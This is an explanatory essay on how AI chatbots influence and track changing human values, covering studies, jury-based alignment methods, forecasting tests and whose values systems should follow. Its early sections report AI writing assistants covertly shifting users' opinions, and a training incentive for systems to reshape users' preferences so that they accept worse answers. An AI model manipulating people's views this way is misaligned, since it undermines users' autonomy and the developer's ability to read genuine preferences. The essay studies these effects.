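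Hidden influence can be much stronger when the subject is certain to come up. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Some used an AI system that suggested how to finish their sentences and always favoured one side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that their attitudes moved about 0.5 points towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they rejected its suggestions. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them about it made little difference.

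That is about ten times the stealth effect Velez and colleagues found, and close to the effect of their open conversation. The issues and participants differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that secrecy matters less than whether people are already thinking about the subject. The stealth result is therefore less reassuring when users raise the subject themselves. A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot about sex gives it an opening to discuss the subject, which the basic-income chatbot usually lacked, although neither experiment shows how teenagers would respond.

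Small effects also matter more when they shift a society's values than when they influence a single conversation. Over the long run, support for same-sex marriage rose by an average of 1 point about every seven months. If a widely used chatbot could move opinion on a moral question by 1 point in eight weeks, and the effect lasted, opinion would be changing faster than that. However, Velez and colleagues did not find clear evidence that the effect grew over time, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues.

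Developers who look at people's actions instead of their opinions can also be misled. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. But the chatbot versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. A petition against a guardrail could therefore gain thousands of extra signatures without a matching change in anyone's values.

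### Learning from opinions the system helped to form

Suppose 600 of a chatbot's 1,000 users prefer cautious answers about sex, so its developer makes the answers cautious. Over the next year, these answers persuade 20 of the other 400 users to prefer caution. The developer's next survey finds 620 in favour, and the developer responds by making the answers even more cautious. But the increase is not independent evidence about what the rule should be, because the developer's own policy caused it.

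*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can implicitly reward an AI system for influencing them. For example, a system scored on user satisfaction can raise its score by improving its answers or by making users content with worse ones. Judging it only by users' original preferences would avoid that incentive, but could also penalise it for giving someone a good reason to change their mind. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use.

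*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop can entrench a population's beliefs, including false ones. In its mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes observations and also learns from the AI, which learns from everyone. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

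The outcome depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. If the AI gives each of *n* people's opinions a weight *a*, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight *b*, then each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled evidence by *nab*. When *nab* is below 1, the group eventually finds the right answer. With 100 people, *nab* is 1 if both weights are 0.1 and 4 if both are 0.2. In the second case, the recycled evidence quadruples on each trip while fresh observations arrive at a steady rate, so early errors soon outweigh everything learned later and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

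Applying this formula to a billion users would not show that lock-in is inevitable. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge counteract lock-in. The model also assumes that a correct answer exists. Many moral questions may not have one, though a developer could still mistake recycled agreement for new support.

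The researchers also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The authority read everyone's opinion and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language. However, the simulated people had nobody else to consult and received no new facts, and copies of one model may agree more readily than people do.

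Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied a year of conversations from WildChat, a public collection with about 167,000 users. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three model updates they could study. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers do not know why the drops occurred. People may also use a new version for different work without changing their values.

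This loop can also run through written feedback. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) concerns how AI help changes what readers believe a writer thinks. When a developer reads thousands of complaints that users drafted with its own chatbot, some of the opinions in them may come from the chatbot.

To estimate its own influence, a developer needs evidence from people its system has not reached. It could survey people who don't use the chatbot, but they differ from users in other ways, and the chatbot may influence them indirectly through users they talk to. A staged release offers a fairer comparison if the developer randomly chooses who gets the new policy first and asks both groups the same questions about values before everyone else receives it. Detecting a small effect this way requires a large sample. When opinion is evenly divided, a 1-point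 margin of error on the difference between the groups requires about 19,000 respondents in each. A large AI company could afford such a survey far more easily than most outside researchers, but it would also decide whether to publish evidence that its product was changing people's values.

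## Can an AI system follow or forecast changing values by itself?

A developer that surveys people's values still has to change its model's behaviour to match the results, and retraining a large model each time is expensive. Freedman (2026) argues in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that developers will put off updates because of this expense. To illustrate the danger, Freedman imagines that the scientists who met at Dartmouth in 1956 to create AI had succeeded, and that everyone still relied on a system with those scientists' values. Freedman proposes a cheap way for a system to follow values after they change, while other researchers want systems to forecast the change.

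### A jury with changing members

Freedman's method has three stages. In the first, many people choose between pairs of answers, and a learning algorithm finds a few shared dimensions that explain how their preferences differ. Each person has one weight per dimension. To calculate a person's score for an answer, the method multiplies the answer's rating on each dimension by the person's weight for that dimension, then adds the results.

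Freedman's test used six dimensions: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to contribution), loyalty, authority and purity. One question was whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. An unconditional yes was rated 2 on care, 2 on equality, −1.5 on proportionality, −1.5 on authority and 0 on the rest. A typical 21st-century progressive in the test had weights of 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and −0.4 on those four dimensions, respectively, so the answer scores 2.4 + 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 5.1. A typical 16th-century traditionalist had weights of 0.5, −1.0, 0.8 and 1.2, so the same answer scores −4.0.

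In the second stage, the chatbot writes several candidate answers to a user's question. A jury of these personal preference models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

In the third stage, new people periodically answer a small selection of the original questions to keep the jury current. The developer keeps the shared dimensions fixed and calculates only the new people's weights, which takes very little computing. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights, and used 20 in the test.

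Unlike a filter, a jury can choose a franker answer over a cautious one, but only from the answers the chatbot writes. If the chatbot's training leads it to write ten evasive answers about contraception, a jury modelled on frank parents must choose the least evasive one.

### How far behind can the jury fall?

Freedman proves a limit on the gap between the jury's values and the population's. The proof compares the directions of people's weights, so the distance between two people runs from 0, for identical priorities, to 2, for opposite ones. If the jury keeps everyone recruited in the last *w* periods, and the population's values move by at most *d* per period, the gap is at most

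estimation error + sampling error + (*w* − 1)*d*/2

Estimation error arises because a few choices give only a rough picture of each juror, and sampling error arises because the jurors are a limited sample. The last term, staleness, measures how far the jurors lag behind the population. This period's recruits are up to date, last period's may be behind by *d*, and the oldest by (*w* − 1)*d*, so the average lag is at most (*w* − 1)*d*/2. If *d* is 0.02 and *w* is 8, individual jurors lag by 0 to 0.14, and the staleness term is 0.07. That is like turning every juror's priorities about 4 degrees away from the population's.

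Keeping jurors for longer makes the jury larger but more dated. Freedman's analysis suggests that, with six dimensions, sampling error is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the fifth root of the number of jurors. The table below assumes that sampling error equals this value exactly, with 100 recruits per period and a *d* of 0.02.

| Periods kept | Jurors | Sampling error | Staleness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
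| 1 | 100 | 0.398 | 0 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.347 | 0.01 | 0.357 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.302 | 0.03 | 0.332 |
| 6 | 600 | 0.278 | 0.05 | 0.328 |
| 8 | 800 | 0.263 | 0.07 | 0.333 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 0.229 | 0.15 | 0.379 |

Under these assumptions, the developer should keep six periods of jurors, or only one or two if values changed five times as fast. Recruiting more jurors each period would reduce the sampling error, but halving it would take about 32 times as many.

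The limit applies to the spread of values on the jury and doesn't guarantee the right verdict. A tiny gap can change the winner when opinion is divided 51 to 49, while a much larger one may not change the result of a 90 to 10 vote.

### Jurors from three centuries

Nobody has preference data from the future, so Freedman tested the method on three juries of 30 simulated people, one each from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. On women's rights, the 16th-century jury chose an answer that denied those rights on the grounds that heaven had set man over woman. The 20th-century jury preferred to give women the vote because they had earned it through war work, and the 21st-century jury chose unconditional equality. The estimated and true weights ranked pairs of answers the same way 86% to 91% of the time.

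The answer chosen by a jury with ten members from each century depended on the voting rule. The jury usually refused women equal rights under instant runoff, but usually chose the answer about war work under Copeland's method. The choice of rule therefore matters most when jurors disagree, regardless of which rule is fairest.

Freedman set each century's weights by hand, and acknowledges that the verdict of a jury from one period "largely follows by construction". Claude Opus 5 wrote the candidate answers and rated them on the six dimensions. Those dimensions came from a modern questionnaire, so the test skipped the step of learning them from people's choices. The test shows that the parts work together, but it isn't evidence that the method can track a real change in values.

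### A concern the dimensions leave out

Suppose people come to think that chatbots should encourage teenagers to take intimate questions to someone they trust, because relying on a machine weakens human relationships. A chatbot writes two answers to our 15-year-old's question about contraception. Both give the same facts and get the same ratings on all six dimensions, but only one suggests talking to an older sister. Every juror must then score the two answers equally, whatever weights the juror uses. Even if all the new recruits prefer the one that mentions the sister, the method can only treat their preference as noise.

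Freedman's limit does not protect against this, because it represents each person by the closest match that the fixed dimensions allow. The calculated gap could be zero even if the jury ignored what people cared about most. The new concern might not appear in the data, since recruits answer questions from the original set.

Dimensions learned from real choices could capture more than six chosen in advance, but they would still describe how people differed when the developer first collected the data. A developer could check whether the dimensions were out of date by adding some new questions each time and measuring how well the jury models predict recruits' answers to them. If accuracy dropped from 90% to 75%, for example, the developer would probably need to learn the dimensions again, the expensive step the method is meant to avoid.

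### When the system also pulls on its users

An assistant that learns each user's values may also influence them, and slow updating then does more harm. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant estimates its user's values and draws the user towards that estimate, which is always somewhat out of date. Meanwhile, social conditions change steadily and people adapt to them.

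If *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *u* the speed at which it updates its estimate and *p* the speed at which people adapt, a person ends up (*a* + *u*)/(*up*) time steps behind conditions. With the model's default settings (*a* = 0.1, *u* = 0.1, *p* = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. An assistant that updated five times as fast would cut the lag to 24 steps, still 4 more than without its pull.

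The model assumes that some set of values suits each period best and that people do better the closer their own values are to it. Anyone who resisted a cruel new norm would count in the model as poorly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues don't present that assumption as an ethical claim, and they note that resisting a social change can be morally necessary.

### Following, predicting and co-evolving

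In *ProgressGym*, an older proposal, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that AI systems should learn from history how values change, because a system that only follows current values tends to reinforce them, along with any moral errors they contain. They used 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 to train two versions of the language model Llama 3 for each of nine centuries. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time.

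ProgressGym sets three tasks. In the first, called "following", an AI system receives each century's preferences in turn and scores well if it matches them. In the prediction task, it scores well if it matches the preferences of later centuries. In the co-evolution task, the system's answers also retrain the simulated people, and the score depends on how close those people come to the values of later centuries.

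Qiu and colleagues tried two broad approaches. One trains the system on the latest preferences, and the other projects the trend forward and trains it on the projection. They combined each with RLHF, which first trains a separate model to score answers, and with DPO, which learns directly from people's choices. These are the best scores for each combination, where higher is better:

| Task | RLHF, latest values | RLHF, projected values | DPO, latest values | DPO, projected values |
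|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 4.28 | 6.75 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Predict | 23.25 | 29.49 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Co-evolve | 38.65 | Failed | 36.65 | 38.96 |

Projecting the trend helped RLHF considerably on the first two tasks but made DPO slightly worse. The best result on the prediction task came from a system that learned the latest values without projecting the trend. In the co-evolution task, projection gave the highest score with DPO, but with RLHF it left the model unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

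The historical models are also doubtful substitutes for historical people. Qiu and colleagues found that the models had only a limited ability to reflect past trends in values, and nearly all the texts are in English. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to act as though it lived in the past does not reliably remove its later knowledge. The historical models are modern models retrained on old books, which goes further than an instruction, but a model already trained on texts about the abolition of slavery may still use that knowledge when it "predicts" the 19th century. Newer models such as Talkie, which its developers trained from scratch on text published before 1930, would allow a fairer test.

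### Forecasting the next survey

Opinion surveys are a firmer check on forecasts than simulated centuries are. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, gave GPT-4o some of the General Social Survey's figures on same-sex relations up to 2021 and asked what share of Americans would call such relations "not wrong" in 2024. GPT-4o predicted 69%, with a supposed 90% chance that the answer would fall between 66% and 72%. The survey found about 55%. Repeating the 2021 figure, which Ghenis puts at 62%, would have missed by about 7 points, half of GPT-4o's error.

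The prompt described GPT-4o as a social scientist in 2021, but its training data ran to October 2023. By then NORC had released the 2022 survey, in which acceptance had stopped rising. GPT-4o may therefore have been trained on evidence that the trend was weakening and still predicted that it would continue.

Ghenis also ran a retrospective test on 16 other questions, asking an older OpenAI model to predict the 2024 answers from figures up to 2010. The model's average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change, so it did 1.44 times as well. Ghenis's introduction gives an advantage of 2.2 times over statistical forecasting methods, and the related book chapter *Simulating Values* repeats it, but the errors listed for the 16 questions support 1.44. Ghenis also reports that the model got the direction of change right on 15 questions, but the list marks two as wrong, leaving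 14 correct.

Even the smaller advantage may be overstated. The older model's training data ran to September 2021, so it could have included survey results up to 2018, which would turn a 14-year forecast into a six-year one. Ghenis acknowledges this, and also that choosing questions on which opinion had moved may have made the model's results look better. When the model was wrong, it typically predicted too little change. For example, it predicted that support for legal abortion for any reason would rise by 2 points, but support rose by 16.

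Researchers have found the same caution in other tests. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to estimate how people in 72 countries had answered the same survey question in two different years. When opinion had changed noticeably, both of a model's estimates were closer to the real answers from just one of those years in 80% to 87% of cases. The models estimated the direction of large changes better than their size, but on questions about democracy and social inequality they got even the direction right only about half the time.

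When the question gave no date, the models' estimates best matched the most recent survey in only 46% to 48% of cases. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) was more favourable, finding that models match recent opinion better than older opinion. Both findings could be true, because the latest survey can be the most common match and still account for less than half of cases. A developer can't assume that a model's answers reflect current opinion, let alone that they can predict future opinion.

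AI models can predict changing values better when they have more information. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) predicted the most common survey answers of social groups in China and the United States, such as young women with high incomes. One model scored 52% on American groups when it had only their characteristics, 68% after training on their past answers, and 78% when it also had major news events. But some of these events happened between the last known survey and the one it had to predict, so a real forecaster would not know about them in advance.

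Predicting a group's most common answer is easier than predicting a change in its views. Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the cases where opinion had shifted. A forecaster could therefore do well by repeating the previous answer. Pi and colleagues did not include that simple method in their comparison.

### Later is not the same as better

The share of people surveyed in Bangladesh who called army rule a good way to govern the country rose from about 7% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. Someone who had predicted this in 1996 would have been an excellent forecaster, but the forecast would have been no reason to think that army rule was good. Showing that would have required arguments about what armies do in power, and those arguments would have been just as strong or weak if opinion had moved the other way.

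ProgressGym's scoring blurs this difference. Qiu and colleagues wanted to avoid deciding in advance which values were better, so their prediction task rewards a system for being close to the values of later centuries. This works well for the abolition of slavery, which most people now regard as progress. But if values became crueller in a later century, the same scoring would reward a system for adopting them early.

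Ghenis accepts that a forecast has no moral authority and should only inform democratic debate. A more ambitious version would forecast what people would value if they had plenty of resources, good information and time to reflect. As a clue, Ghenis notes that 67% of the richest quarter of Americans accept same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter. But rich and poor people also differ in education and much else, and Ghenis agrees the figures don't show that money changes values. A forecast about an imaginary society also lacks the main attraction of forecasting, because no survey can prove it wrong.

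Acting on a forecast of people's future values means overriding the values they hold now, even if the forecast is correct. If a developer had known in 1996 that most Americans would one day support same-sex marriage and had adopted that view at once, it would have overruled about seven in ten of the people it served. Some would call that moral leadership, but the developer would have to justify it by arguing that the later view was right, and it could have done that without a forecast.

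### Automatic or deliberate revision?

Coverage is a stronger reason than speed to let an AI system update its own values. A policy with 200 clauses, applied in 50 countries, raises 10,000 questions about whether a clause still fits local values, and no committee could examine them all every year. Speed matters less because a company that revises its policy as often as OpenAI does can already keep up with slow changes in opinion.

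An automatic system can also respond to changes that haven't happened. Suppose opinion on a rule is steady at 51% in favour, and the system adopts the majority view of a new random sample of 1,000 people every three months. About a quarter of the samples would show a majority against, so the rule would change back and forth although nobody's values had changed. The developer could prevent much of this by requiring a clear majority in two samples in a row before the rule changes, but that wouldn't protect a minority against a real and lasting turn in public opinion.

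Deliberate revision at least lets somebody refuse a change, and requires them to give a reason that others can dispute. Freedman argues that a jury is easier to examine than a single model trained on everyone's pooled preferences, because an auditor can see how each juror voted. This is an improvement, but the auditor can't learn from the votes why the majority was right. Human revision has failings too, since lawsuits and product launches have often decided its timing.

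The two approaches can be combined. A regularly refreshed jury could measure how opinion has moved and propose changes. The developer could let small changes, such as how formal an answer should be, take effect automatically. Anything that affects someone's safety or rights could go to named people with a deadline for deciding. Some protections could be off limits to the jury. Forecasts would help the developer decide which rules to review first, since an unnecessary review does much less damage than a wrong rule.

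The staff responsible may still approve whatever the jury proposes, particularly if they receive hundreds of proposals a month. A developer could guard against this by mixing in a few proposals it knows to be bad and publishing how often the staff reject proposals.

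## Whose values should a system track?

A jury represents only the people a developer recruits for it, so the developer must first choose a population. That choice can make a system refuse a request it would otherwise have helped with. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that no single set of values applies to everyone, and that combining different people's values is an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

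### One question in two countries

Suppose a 25-year-old asks a chatbot how to start hormone treatment for a gender transition. In Country L the treatment is legal, but public support for allowing it has fallen from 60% to 45% in ten years. Country B bans the treatment, but support there has risen from 30% to 55%. The countries are invented, but real opinion on this subject also changes. Gallup, for example, has reported a record low in acceptance of changing one's gender.

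| Whose values decide | Likely reply in Country L | Likely reply in Country B |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Explains how to get treatment | Explains how, perhaps by going abroad |
| The company | Whatever company policy says | The same, unless the company has a local policy |
| The national majority | Declines | Explains |
| The law | Explains | Declines |
| People most affected | Depends on who counts as affected | Depends on who counts as affected |
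| Experts | Follows current medical guidance | The same, if the experts are international |
| All humanity | Gives facts about safety and the law | The same |
| People's values on reflection | Unknown | Unknown |

### Users and companies

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) quotes Jan Leike and colleagues, who framed alignment as building agents that act on the user's intentions. Users know their own lives better than any company does, and they bear many of the consequences. A system that follows its user can also change as soon as the user does.

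But people sometimes want things that harm themselves or others. They also lower their hopes to fit their circumstances, as the economist Amartya Sen observed. A 25-year-old who grew up in Country B might ask only how to hide their feelings, because nobody suggested an alternative. A chatbot that did exactly what this user asked would help preserve the attitudes that kept them from asking for more.

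Vassilev, the NIST scientist, would leave the choice to the organisation that runs the system. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) proposes that a model should faithfully adopt the policy of the organisation using it. A clinic and a religious charity could then each have an assistant suited to its work, and users would know whom to hold responsible for the assistant's rules.

However, the 25-year-old has no say in how the company chooses its values. Those values may also change for reasons unrelated to ethics, as when Anthropic loosened its safety commitments under competition. Even the company may not know which values its model applies. *Whose Alignment?* found that, in one field, models with similarly accurate answers could differ greatly in how well they followed an organisation's way of making decisions.

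### Majorities and laws

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers a good argument for majority rule, and Gabriel applies that argument to AI. When the majority decides, more people live under rules they have endorsed. Counting each person once also treats people as equals.

People have preferences about how others live, and if those preferences count automatically, a majority in Country L can deny information to someone whose treatment hardly affects them. Majority rule also turns gradual change into sudden change. Support in Country L fell by an average of 1.5 points a year, so at a steady pace it would have dropped below 50% in the seventh year. A chatbot that followed the majority would have switched from helping to refusing that year, although opinion had barely moved.

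The US Department of Defense has argued that the law should set the limit on what a customer may do with AI. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the department gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes". After the dispute, early in 2026, federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department's position has some democratic appeal, because citizens can usually challenge a law through elections and courts but cannot vote out a company's managers.

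Laws can lag behind opinion, as in Country B, where most people now reject the ban. They can also change too fast if a small group takes control of the government. A chatbot whose guardrails follow the law might then suddenly start acting against some of its users. Companies have to obey the law wherever they operate, but they do not have to provide every service it allows.

### Those affected, experts and everyone else

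Another answer gives more weight to the people a rule affects most. Tzeng and Dignum describe work by Friedman and colleagues, who design technology around the values of its direct users and others it affects. The people affected often know about harms that a national survey would miss. A survey of 1,000 adults, for example, might include only a handful of transgender people.

However, choosing who counts as affected can decide the result. A developer might consult only transgender people, or also people who regret transitioning, doctors and relatives. If the user were the 15-year-old in our example, parents would have a much stronger claim to be heard. The people who should be consulted also change over time. No survey today can identify who will regret treatment in ten years, or who will regret having gone without it.

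To defend rule by experts, Plato compared a state to a ship, which needs a trained navigator more than a popular one. An AI system could similarly learn good conduct by imitating a moral expert, but Gabriel asks who that expert would be. A doctor can tell the 25-year-old how often hormones cause blood clots, but medical training does not settle how much risk is worth taking to live as a woman.

Experts can also entrench a mistake, or correct one before the public does. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. When it dropped the classification, only 11% of Americans called same-sex relations "not wrong at all". A chatbot that followed psychiatrists would have been wrong by today's standards until 1973, and then decades ahead of public opinion.

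Some philosophers look for values that all humanity can share. Jack Donnelly argues that human rights have many foundations, so people can support the same right for different reasons. Gabriel notes that scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But agreement is widest on protection from violence, and much weaker on what governments must provide. The chatbot could not determine from a shared right to health care whether hormone treatment counts as health care. Worldwide agreement also changes slowly, which protects people from a sudden national backlash but delays new protections.

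Finally, a system could follow what people would want after reflection. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. This could correct prejudices that people would abandon if they understood them better, and it would ignore passing moods. However, researchers can't check the result with a survey. Gabriel points out that, in David Hume's view, a fully informed and rational person could still have cruel aims. Whoever ran the calculation would also have to decide what counts as improvement.

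### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel argues that developers should stop looking for the correct moral theory to build into AI. Every major theory has some implications that most people find unacceptable. Even if somebody found the right theory, evidence and argument would not persuade everyone, so building it into a powerful technology would force it on people who reasonably disagreed. Gabriel therefore asks whether people who disagree about morality could accept a fair way of choosing principles.

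One solution is what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people keep their own moral and religious beliefs but agree on rules for a particular subject. For example, a nurse who thinks lying is a sin and a libertarian who cares about informed choice could both accept that a chatbot must not misstate the risks of hormones, without accepting each other's reasons.

Rawls also proposed choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", where people do not know their own beliefs or position in society. In our case, they would not know whether they were transgender, regretted a transition, had a transgender child or lived in Country B. Gabriel thinks people in this position would want AI to be safe, would rule out actions that benefit nobody, and might give priority to the worst off. They would probably also want accurate information about medical risks and the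 law. They could still disagree about whether a chatbot should help someone get around a ban.

Existing agreement on AI ethics is more limited than it appears. Gabriel cites a study of 84 sets of AI principles, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but differed on what these words required. The study also found that companies and industry groups had written the largest share, and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

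A deeper objection is to the starting premise of Gabriel's approach, that people are free and equal. Someone who believes that God set different duties for men and women may reject that premise, and so may not accept principles derived from it as fair. The approach cannot satisfy everyone, but it gives dissenters a better reason to comply than the claim that the developer's morality is correct.

The approach can allow for change because people can revise an agreement when they see how it works. Gabriel wants principles to be stable but warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices. These aims are in tension because people revising the agreement have to distinguish a principle that is merely unpopular from one that is wrong.

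### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer that doesn't want to choose one set of values can try to represent several. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this.

Under **Overton pluralism**, a chatbot shows the user the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a particular time. If a user asked whether the 25-year-old should transition, the chatbot would give the main arguments for and against. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. A developer could find such answers by surveying people, grouping their responses and setting a minimum level of support.

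This method lets a system include growing minority views before they become majority views. With a minimum of 10%, a chatbot in 1996 would have included the case for same-sex marriage, which had 27% support. It would still have left out any reform with 3% support, however good the arguments for it. It would also drop a view entirely if support fell from 11% to 9%. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen range can create false balance between strong and weak positions. They suggest showing how much support each answer has, though the models of the time were poor at this.

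**Distributional pluralism** makes the model give each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 45% of people in Country L support treatment, the chatbot supports it in 45% of its replies. This is useful for simulating a survey, and the replies can follow each percentage-point change in opinion if the developer keeps supplying new data. It would be a strange way to give advice, because two people asking the same question would get opposing answers about half the time. The model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and somebody still has to choose the population. Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that standard alignment training makes models match real populations less well.

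**Steerable pluralism** lets a model adopt a particular perspective on request. The 25-year-old could ask for a Catholic, feminist or medical view, and a developer could steer the model towards local customs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as steerable pluralism. Users who change their minds can ask for a different perspective. However, the model's account of Catholic beliefs may be years out of date, and may reduce a varied group to a stereotype. Developers must also decide which perspectives to forbid, and that list can become outdated.

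How easily developers can update these systems depends on how they build them. *VITAL* (2025) tested all three forms on health questions. Prompting a general model covered more of the relevant values than combining it with models trained to represent particular communities. If a prompt is enough, a developer can revise it as soon as the range of reasonable views changes. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several views. This makes the system simpler, but changing the range of views might require more training.

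### Why no voting rule can meet every demand

Pluralism is less help when a developer needs a single rule, such as whether a chatbot may help users find a clinic. Suppose people vote on three rules for questions about transition: full help, bare facts or refusal. The voters form three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Full help | Bare facts | Refusal |
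| Cautious voters | Bare facts | Refusal | Full help |
| Opponents | Refusal | Full help | Bare facts |

Opponents put bare facts last because they fear people will treat themselves without a doctor. Two thirds of voters prefer full help to bare facts, two thirds prefer bare facts to refusal, and two thirds prefer refusal to full help. Whichever rule the developer adopts, there is another that two thirds of voters prefer.

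Suppose the developer starts with bare facts and each year holds a vote between the current rule and the one that beats it. The rule would change to full help, then refusal, then back to bare facts. Every change would have two-thirds support, and an observer might conclude that values were changing rapidly, although nobody had changed their mind.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

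- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Developers already face this problem when they train models on pooled preferences. Freedman cites a proof that standard training of this kind acts like the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Suppose 60 people rank full help first, bare facts second and refusal last, while 40 rank bare facts first, refusal second and full help last. Bare facts win with 140 points, ahead of full help with 120 and refusal with 40. If the developer removes refusal, which nobody ranked first, full help wins by 60 votes to 40. The choice of which answers to compare can therefore decide the result.

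The Borda count can also give too little weight to minorities. Rankings in general do not record how much an answer matters to each voter. Ninety-five people who mildly dislike the subject can outvote five who need the information for their health.

Voting can still be useful despite Arrow's result, since a developer can decide which condition matters least for a particular question. Gabriel also describes Mahendra Prasad's proposal to give different decisions different levels of authority. Simple procedures could change ordinary rules, while an AI system's basic goals would need much stronger public endorsement.

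### A fixed core and a revisable outer layer

A developer could apply the same idea to rights by fixing a small core of them and letting users, experts or majorities revise everything else. The core might forbid the chatbot to deceive the 25-year-old about medical risks, encourage violence against them or help someone expose them to violence. The revisable rules could determine how the chatbot discusses the arguments about transition and whether it recommends particular clinics, so opinion in Country L could make it more reserved without making it lie.

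Each way of setting the core has a weakness. A company can act quickly but may put its own interests first. National legislatures have more authority, but they would write different cores for the same global product. An international treaty would have wider support, but governments that persecute minorities would help write it. A reasonable compromise would be for a company to start with rights that most countries have already accepted, publish its interpretation of them, and let an outside body review any change. Neither the company nor any single government should be able to dismiss that body's members.

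A fixed core can also lock in one period's values. Suppose a developer in 1996 had defined marriage in its system's core as a union of a man and a woman, and had required 75% public support to change the definition. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's surveys peaked at 71%, so the old definition would still be in force.

Rights documents also reflect their time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, bans discrimination by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. It does not mention sexual orientation or gender identity, but its list ends with "other status", which has allowed later readers to extend its protection without rewriting it.

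The philosopher Henry Shue's account of human rights could make such extensions less arbitrary. As Gabriel explains, Shue sees human rights as guarantees against "standard threats", which can change. A core written this way could protect people from exposure or persecution and leave the list of current threats to regular review. Reviewers could then add threats that didn't exist in 1948, such as chatbot records that reveal a user is transgender.

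A developer could also make protections easier to add than to remove. For instance, adding one might take a simple majority of the outside body, while removing one might take two votes five years apart. This would give minorities time to respond to a backlash. But rights can conflict. Adding a parent's right to information, for example, might weaken a teenager's right to privacy, and that disputed choice would then be hard to reverse. To prevent this, the body would have to treat any addition that narrows an existing right as a removal.

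### What governments already require

The US government has already acted on this unsettled question. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). Trump justified the order partly by appealing to the majority, saying that "the American people" did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

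The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an ideological dogma and lists "transgenderism" among the concepts that DEI promotes. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A federal chatbot could probably give the 25-year-old medical facts, or a supportive argument on request, but might break the rule by volunteering that argument. The rule should also cover a volunteered argument against transition, although DEI is the only dogma the order names. Applying the rule requires deciding which statements about gender are facts and which are ideology, and people on each side would decide differently.

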